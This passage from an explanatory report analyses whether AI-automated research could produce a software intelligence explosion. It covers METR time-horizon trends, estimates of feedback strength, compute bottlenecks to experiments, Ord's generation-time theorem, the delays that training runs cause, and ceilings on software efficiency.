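The horizon's growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times on a task would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This matters little for the capability return, which depends on how fast the horizon grows and not on its level. It remains untested whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter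 than they are for a typical expert, and the true doubling time could be different.

Tadepalli's method also works only if longer tasks are harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes this easier range may overstate how fast the horizon will grow afterwards. For tasks longer than half an hour, which matter most for the remaining work, the result supports using length as a measure of difficulty, at least for METR's tasks.

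The assumption of a sharp cut-off fits the evidence less well. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Agents had also completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months, longer than the agents' measured horizons suggested they could manage.

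Agents do much worse when success is hard to check. Unlike much real research, METR's tasks mostly have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests to longer, more open-ended work. One task was to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI systems' designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

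Designing an evaluation may take a person no longer than fixing a difficult bug, so a longer time horizon doesn't guarantee that AI can design one. If AI could never do some tasks of this kind, however long its time horizon became, the human-only share would stop shrinking and an explosion could not continue indefinitely. Even then, if people permanently had to do 5% of the work, research effort could rise 20-fold with σ at zero and about 2,200-fold with σ at 0.61. With λ at 0.6, those increases would make software progress about 6 and 100 times as fast, respectively, if experiments did not hold it back.

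### Measuring the links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues treat the loop as a chain of quantities and estimate how strongly each one responds to the one before, so they don't have to describe the tasks. Economists call this a reduced-form approach, because it measures the overall response without modelling what produces it. Multiplying the responses shows whether an improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller improvement on the next pass through the loop.

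To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many benchmarks into one score. Their chain has three links:

- **Research effort to software.** This link is r. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1.
- **Software to capability.** Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. They get this from the relationship between training compute and ECI, assuming that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in effective compute from more chips.
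- **Capability to research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this link, so they calculate how strong it would need to be.

With r at 1, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of software more than doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 ECI points, this means each point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated their labour uplift at about 4. If uplift was 1 in February 2025, it has grown by about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase over the same 16 points.

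Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period. They think the engineers' estimate of 4 is very likely too high. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so total effort would have risen by less than the uplift. But 9% is an average, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is also uncertain. Each point would have to add only about 10% if r were 1.5, but about 19% if r were 0.8.

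They also suggest estimating the missing link from company budgets. If a company spends efficiently, 1% more AI labour should raise research effort by 1% times the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. By estimates based on a 2023 study, one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more AI workers, so each point could add 15% to research effort only if AI workers accounted for at least half of research spending. No company publishes this share, and the 2023 estimates may badly understate what better models are worth now.

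A loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. AI may be good at improving some parts of a training system and poor at improving others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to it can never make the whole system more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Progress would then stall until AI could also improve the other process.

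METR saw something similar when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to apple picking, where AI quickly picks everything it can reach and adding more pickers of the same height does little. In Tadepalli's terms, this is the ceiling on what greater efficiency can achieve without greater capability.

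The threshold result is compatible with Tadepalli's simulations, about half of which end in an explosion, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and still become strong enough later. Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, when AI does most of the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now. When AI supplies little of the labour, improving it has only a small effect on the total. For example, if AI labour is a quarter of human labour, doubling it raises total labour by 20%.

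In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, now thinks the link between ECI and AI labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI apparently produced a large rise in AI labour. If AI did not cause the speed-up, the finding implies that progress has become easier for a given amount of research effort, which also strengthens the loop.

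Davidson is less sure how much further extra labour can raise research effort. Progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in the supply of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back as the AI workforce grows, and he thinks an explosion "could go either way".

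## Whether experiments limit the loop

AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works without testing it. They usually have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them, which takes computing power. Automated researchers could produce ideas much faster than people do, but if the stock of chips is fixed, they would have no additional chips to test those ideas. The task model in the last section covers only labour, and Tadepalli notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour. If so, his simulations overstate the likelihood of an explosion.

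Laboratories already use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% to train the final versions of its models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

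Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* compares AI with other kinds of software. AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. The match suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether extra labour could have produced the same progress.

### Two formulas for labour and compute

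The simpler way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists often use for labour and capital:

R = L^a × E^(1−a)

R is research effort, L is labour and E is experiment compute, each as a multiple of its starting level. The exponent a, between zero and one, sets how much labour matters. If a is 0.5 and compute is fixed, a hundredfold rise in labour raises research effort tenfold. Each further hundredfold rise multiplies research effort by ten again, without limit. The Gemini researcher's guess corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7 on compute, which would leave about 0.3 for labour.

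The other way is the constant-elasticity form, which is the formula from the last section with two inputs in place of many tasks. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses it to make the objection about experiments precise:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here σ measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. As before, ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ. When σ is one, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5. When σ is below one and compute is fixed, research effort approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) as labour grows. The table shows how much research effort rises for a given increase in labour.

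| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |

The rows give similar results at first. With ten times the labour, which is roughly Cotra's estimate of Anthropic's labour uplift, research effort rises 3.2-fold in the top row and 2.3-fold in the bottom one. We therefore can't use the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to determine which row is right, even leaving aside the dispute over how much of the doubling came from extra computing power.

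The ceilings also depend on two of Davidson's modelling choices. He applies the formula directly to the pace of software progress, which in effect leaves out the parallel-work penalty. Including the penalty, with λ at 0.6, would turn a 32-fold ceiling on research effort into an eightfold ceiling on the pace. He also gives labour and compute equal weights. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling on research effort would fall from 32 to about 8 with ρ at −0.2, and from 4 to about 2 with ρ at −0.5.

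Nobody had measured σ for AI research when Epoch AI raised the objection, so it looked at other industries. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, close to the value in the fourth row of the table. Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck this strong would end any software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. It conceded that AI research might be unusual, but thought an explosion unlikely by default.

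### What experiments do to the explosion condition

To find out when progress accelerates, we can put AI labour, C × A, into the Cobb-Douglas form and then put the result into the Jones equation. With chips fixed, this gives

dA/dt = constant × A^(a×λ + 1 − β)

The exponent is above one when a × λ is greater than β. The earlier condition was λ greater than β, so including experiments multiplies r by a. An explosion then requires an r above 2 if a is 0.5, or above 3 if a is one-third.

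This adjustment can reverse a forecast. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate a as labour's share of research spending, using the budget argument from the last section. They guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, which puts a at one-third. The adjustment lowers their central estimates of r for three fields of AI from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, all below the threshold. Forethought makes a milder adjustment, lowering its range from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, because it expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips.

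The constant-elasticity form gives a different condition. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above one, labour can replace experiments well enough that the original condition, r above one, applies again. If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers would already be enough to cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. This result describes the long run, and if the ceiling is high, software could improve enormously before research effort reaches it.

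Forethought points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. The argument so far has treated that number as fixed. If researchers learned to train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

Suppose each doubling of A lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles too, and the condition is again that r exceeds one. This holds for any value of σ, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other.

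The gains may not be equal, though, because experiments consist largely of training while AI workers run on inference, and training and inference may not become more efficient at the same rate. If each doubling of A allowed only 41% more experiments (half a doubling), an explosion would require r above 1.5 when a is one-third. With σ below one, research effort would eventually grow only as fast as the number of experiments, and an explosion would require r above 2.

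AI companies use better training methods mainly to build more capable models, and they may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to build. GovAI notes that a more efficient training method reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the final model by the same proportion. If each test must use 1% as much compute as the final model, a laboratory that divides its compute equally between experiments and final training can run 100 tests, however good its software is. It could run more by holding the capability of its largest model fixed for a while and using the saved compute for experiments. But it would then be learning about models of a fixed capability, and might have to check the results again when it resumed scaling up.

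### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, an efficient company should use about σ% more compute per employee.

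Whitfill and Wu's measurements are rough. They measure labour by total headcount, because their source doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They take wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these exist, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed. Training compute is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released in a given year.

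The estimate of σ is based on almost no data about experiment compute. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and the estimate uses that ratio for every company in every year. The ratio seems inconsistent with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments, though the two sources may define research and training differently. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimate of σ would not change, but it could change if the true ratio varied over time.

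Whitfill and Wu fit the data in two ways. In the first, the inputs to research are labour and total experiment compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. They estimate σ at 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. This suggests that labour and compute replace each other easily, and that a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

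In the second version, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if labour couldn't replace these experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

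Both versions start from the same fact, that compute's share of spending rose. They reach opposite conclusions because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Version of the analysis | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
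| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the last row is an important exception. It counts better algorithms as a further cut in the price of experiments, so companies' response looks weaker relative to the fall in price, and σ drops below one. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be on either side of one. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300-fold, which might not matter until late in an explosion.

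The near-frontier estimate has a bigger weakness. Whitfill and Wu assume that experiment compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments each company can run never changes in their data, and only headcount varies. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". On the other hand, if total compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

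Both methods also assume that companies chose the cheapest mix of staff and chips at market prices, which is doubtful for firms growing so fast. A year later, Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, called the findings inconclusive.

### The case that compute would bind late or weakly

Davidson considers the shortage of experiments the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but he doubts that estimates of ρ from the wider economy apply to AI research. Economists' estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could increase AI labour many thousandfold.

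The estimates also measure the effect of a business hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers about two hypothetical companies, one where every researcher is as good as the median employee and one where every researcher is as good as the best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast.

Bottlenecks also tend to look weaker over longer periods. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers and no new machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but managers can eventually reorganise production to make better use of them. Davidson thinks that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Forethought adds that they could remove bugs and design flaws before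 an experiment began, and study each result in more depth.

Some improvements need little experiment compute, such as better scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose). Davidson argues that a company needs only one productive route to better AI, so it can choose the one that a shortage of chips affects least. This is a good argument against applying a single σ to all AI research, but a less convincing one for a long explosion, since the routes that need little compute may run out of improvements before the others do.

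Davidson also finds the lower ceilings implausible. With ρ at −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. He thinks the true limit is almost certainly above 10 times today's pace and probably above 30, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

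Within that range, he says, the choice of ρ makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula only partly supports this. When labour has grown only 1,000-fold, research effort rises dramatically either way, but the increase is 32-fold if ρ is zero and about 10-fold if ρ is −0.2.

In 2025, Davidson very tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite the bottleneck from experiments.

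A commenter on Davidson's post argued against low values of ρ. Compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour of frontier researchers had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now be the scarce input and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but they want more chips. Another commenter replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so its use would grow faster than labour unless the two were perfect complements. Davidson still found the original argument compelling, but only against the version of the model that uses total compute. The history provides little evidence about the version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed much less.

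The first commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company would surely make much slower progress, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level OpenAI has today. Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. He notes that a defender could say the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, but he doubts this because even those researchers could run more experiments automatically or at a larger scale.

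### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's case depends heavily on researchers being able to learn about the largest models from much smaller ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will behave at a larger size is easier than discovering which new method will work best at that size.

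Some improvements show their full value only in large models. GovAI gives the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that found the same pattern across pretraining algorithms, which became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Over five years, that is roughly an 8-fold improvement at small scale and a 98-fold improvement at the frontier. A laboratory that had judged every idea by its results in small models would have seen only a fraction of the benefit.

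Fixed hardware might slow progress for a related reason. Forethought suggests that each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms at a new scale, where easy improvements were still available. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would run out of these easy improvements, and r could be lower than the historical record implies.

Davidson replies that if progress depended on near-frontier experiments, it should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet software kept improving. However, a company that spends a hundred times as much on each model can also spend a hundred times as much on experiments, so the leading companies may have continued to run about the same number of near-frontier experiments. Davidson accepts that this is possible.

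Better extrapolation from small experiments could remove the limit only if it kept improving. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. This speeds up progress but doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because the number of useful experiments is still fixed. The condition becomes easier to meet only if improved AI lets researchers learn from smaller and smaller experiments. GovAI thinks more research could plausibly find better methods of extrapolation, but it calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and says that only more data can settle the question.

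Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many software improvements they find. They would also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the amount of labour too, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The most important test, whether an improvement still works at the frontier, is the hardest to arrange because it requires a frontier-sized training run, and very few organisations have the chips for one.

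## Training cycles and upper limits

When r is above one and experiments do not hold research back, the software level in the Jones equation becomes infinite on a definite date. This happens because, in the equation, every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, and software can improve without limit. In reality, AI systems take time to build, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs.

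### Feedback in steps

Ord compares the AI feedback loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the speaker's sound and sends it back louder each time. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps this short rarely matter, and a smooth curve describes them well enough, but one turn of the AI loop can take months or years.

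Ord calls the length of one turn of the feedback loop the *generation time*, a term that in the study of epidemics means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

Suppose each turn of the loop increases A by A². Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per turn, it would be infinite by the end of the first turn, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

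The stepped version grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. If every turn takes six months, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, however small.

### The singularity theorem

For A to become infinite by some date, then, infinitely many turns must fit in before it. Ord makes this precise in a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth turn and ΔA_n the amount by which that turn raises A. A has a singularity if and only if

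- the lengths of all the turns add up to a finite time (Σ T_n converges), and
- the improvements add up to more than any finite amount (Σ ΔA_n diverges to infinity).

If the turns' lengths have no finite total, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many turns there are. If the lengths have a finite total and the improvements do not, all the turns finish within a finite time, and by then A has passed every finite level.

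*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives an early example. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff calculated that it would halve every two years once AI systems doubled the size of the computer science community. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work of speeding up computers, and faster computers speed up the AI. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the model predicts infinite speed after four years. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down.

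If each new generation of chips took two years to design and make, computer speed would double every two years. If that time could fall to six months but no further, the first doubling would take two years, the second one year, and each later one six months. After four years computers would be 16 times as fast, and from then on their speed would quadruple every year.

The turns also have to shrink quickly enough for a singularity to occur. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) described computers that produce knowledge, which makes computers faster. If speed is proportional to knowledge, the second unit of knowledge takes 1/2 as long as the first, the third takes 1/3 as long, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, the later units take 1/4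 as long as the first, then 1/9, and so on, and all the times together add up to only about 1.6 times the first.

The size of the improvements hardly matters to the theorem, as Ord shows with two extreme cases. There is no singularity if the nth turn takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies A by 2^A. But there is a singularity if the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, even if it adds only 1/n to A.

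The theorem is therefore a poor guide to which process is more dramatic. If A starts at 1 in both, after four turns it has more than 600 digits in the process without a singularity and is about 3 in the process with one. The second process takes about 100 times the length of its first turn to reach the singularity.

### Fast growth without a singularity

In smooth equations, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity looks like an unusual case. The doubly exponential growth described earlier is one example. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that a small change to its equation produces a singularity. If x rises at a rate of x × (1 + log x), it is finite at every date, but squaring the factor in brackets makes x infinite at a finite date.

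When the loop moves in steps, this kind of growth becomes the default. It happens whenever improvements grow more than proportionally with A and the generation time can't shrink to zero. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops are already quick, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements unless slower loops also changed the underlying model.

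If each turn multiplies A by the same factor, Ord expects progress to start out exponential at the speed of human research. It would accelerate as AI shortens the turns, then grow exponentially at a much faster rate once the turns reach their minimum length. Finally, it would level off as A approaches a ceiling.

Doubling time depends on both generation time, which is how long each turn of the loop takes, and how much each turn achieves. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A every two seconds. Suppose A starts at 2 and is squared every six months, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. A never becomes infinite, because each turn still takes six months, but the doubling time approaches zero and could easily be mistaken for a sign of an approaching singularity.

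Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Growth rates alone can also mislead because a laboratory could have a self-sustaining loop before its progress showed any sign of one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay in its equation and finds that the delay affects how soon the strength of the feedback becomes visible.

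Progress could still be fast. Ord points out that even if AI only made the existing trend run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Training runs as a delay

Training is the most obvious source of a long generation time. In early 2025, when Eth and Davidson were writing, pretraining a leading model took several months in large data centres. If each generation of AI can build only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, the feedback loop will be slow however fast the automated researchers think.

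They suggest that developers could get around this by relying more on scaffolding and other improvements that need little training. Developers might also learn to modify parts of an existing model instead of training a new one, or move to a different kind of AI altogether.

Developers could also shorten training runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a threefold gain to finish training in a third of the time and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model better. Companies already choose how long to train by weighing the cost of computing power against the value of finishing early. During an intelligence explosion, a model would soon be out of date, so they would have a strong reason to prefer shorter runs.

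Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They say progress could become extremely fast as long as each run was somewhat shorter than the last. Shrinking runs alone wouldn't guarantee a singularity, because Ord's theorem also requires their lengths to add up to a finite total. But they could allow a great deal of progress before the runs reached their minimum length.

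Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining delays the acceleration of software progress. Under its median assumptions, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, ignoring training time. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the developer must also halve the training time, which uses up a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more explosive case, where the pace would double with every doubling of software efficiency, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two. These estimates assume that developers can finish training sooner by spreading it over enough chips.

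A spreadsheet model in the same note gives much longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all the research, with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
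|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the middle row, a 100-day training run keeps the explosion from finishing within the first year. The two methods disagree because the 20% estimate assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up, while the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives when the runs are still long. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes a gradual start more likely, but it doesn't show whether training runs have become shorter.

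A can still reach infinity in the spreadsheet because the AI never has to restart training from scratch. Chips keep adding to the same system's training, and better algorithms make each further calculation more effective. If every new system needed some minimum training time, A would be finite at every date.

The need for training data could also lengthen each turn of the feedback loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. They learned today's research methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, but no such material will exist for methods that AI invents. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, developers can no longer improve its training data by copying those experts.

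Forethought expects these problems to slow every turn by roughly the same proportion. If each turn takes 50% longer, the whole series also takes 50% longer, and its total length remains finite if it was finite before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. But this argument depends on the proportional slowdown staying roughly constant. If each generation needed proportionally more effort to produce its data than the one before, progress might stop accelerating.

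### Building a ceiling into the model

Even with a minimum generation time, A would keep growing forever in the Jones equation, because ideas get harder to find but never run out. A forecaster who believes A has an upper limit has to add that limit to the model.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, represents an upper limit on software by lowering the returns to research as software improves. With experiment compute fixed, progress accelerates only if a × r is above one, where a is the weight on labour from the last section. Davidson and Houlden give this product a median starting value of 1.2. Each doubling of software then lowers it by the same amount until it reaches zero at the ceiling, where further research achieves nothing.

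Progress stops accelerating long before that. If the product starts at 1.2, it falls to one after software has gone through a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. With a ceiling a trillion (10^12) times the starting level, acceleration ends after a 100-fold improvement. If the product starts at 2.4 instead, acceleration ends after an improvement of about 10 million-fold.

This also means the date of full automation matters. Eth and Davidson point out that r is more likely to be above one if AI takes over research soon, because human researchers and partly automated laboratories will have used up less of the room for improvement.

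The ceiling might be well below the best possible intelligence. Ord suggests that progress could stall because of the limits of neural networks, the limits of the available training data, or a flaw in the AI system that started the process.

Conversely, some measures can become infinite even though the ability they measure has a ceiling. If a machine's reliability rises to 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI system never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, but the system could still be worse than people at other tasks.

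### Estimating the distance from human learning

Forecasters estimate how far away the upper limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. By one estimate, a person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations as the person grows up and learns. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system trained with 10^29 calculations. If the system's calculations are as useful as the brain's, human learning is 100,000 times as efficient, so at least that much improvement is possible.

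The brain is probably not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list several ways to beat it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Data more relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
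| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item is based on a comparison with language models, which developers usually train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion experiences in 30 years, counting one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, they would have far too little data for their size, and a different balance between size and data could give the same performance with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing power. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain could be completely different.

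The gains multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. They then multiply by a gap of 10^2 to 10^6 between AI and human learning, which puts the ceiling between 10^6 and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI system that can do all AI research. The other Forethought note uses a larger system and gives about 10^12.

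Davidson and Houlden say these figures involve a lot of guesswork. The largest historical improvement they could find was about 100-fold, for training a model as good as GPT-2, and it took three years. Human learning shows that much better efficiency is physically possible, but evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning method together, whereas researchers with a fixed stock of chips can change only the software. Forethought is also unsure how much language models have improved at learning from few examples, and whether training from scratch will ever match people.

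### One year and ten years

The two limits matter over different periods. The table shows how many times A multiplies with no limits, with a minimum generation time, and with ceilings at different heights. It uses the earlier case, in which r is 1.2, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of A takes a month. It leaves out experiments and assumes that each turn of the loop doubles A. In the last three rows, r falls steadily to zero, as in Davidson and Houlden's model.

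| Limit | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 million | infinite after 15 months |
| No turn shorter than half a month | 550,000 | about 10^71 |
| Ceiling at 10^16 | 43,000 | 8 billion |
| Ceiling at 10^12 | 19,000 | 170 million |
| Ceiling at 10^6 | 2,600 | 150,000 |

A minimum generation time reduces the one-year figure about 20-fold and removes the infinity, but the ten-year figure is still absurdly large. A ten-year forecast therefore needs a ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 10^6 to 10^16 multiplies the one-year figure by about 17 and the ten-year figure by more than 50,000, so a bad guess about the ceiling distorts the ten-year forecast far more.

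With any of these ceilings, no doubling takes less than about three weeks, so the half-month minimum would make no difference. But if each turn had to take at least two months, A would rise only 64-fold in the first year under any of the three ceilings.

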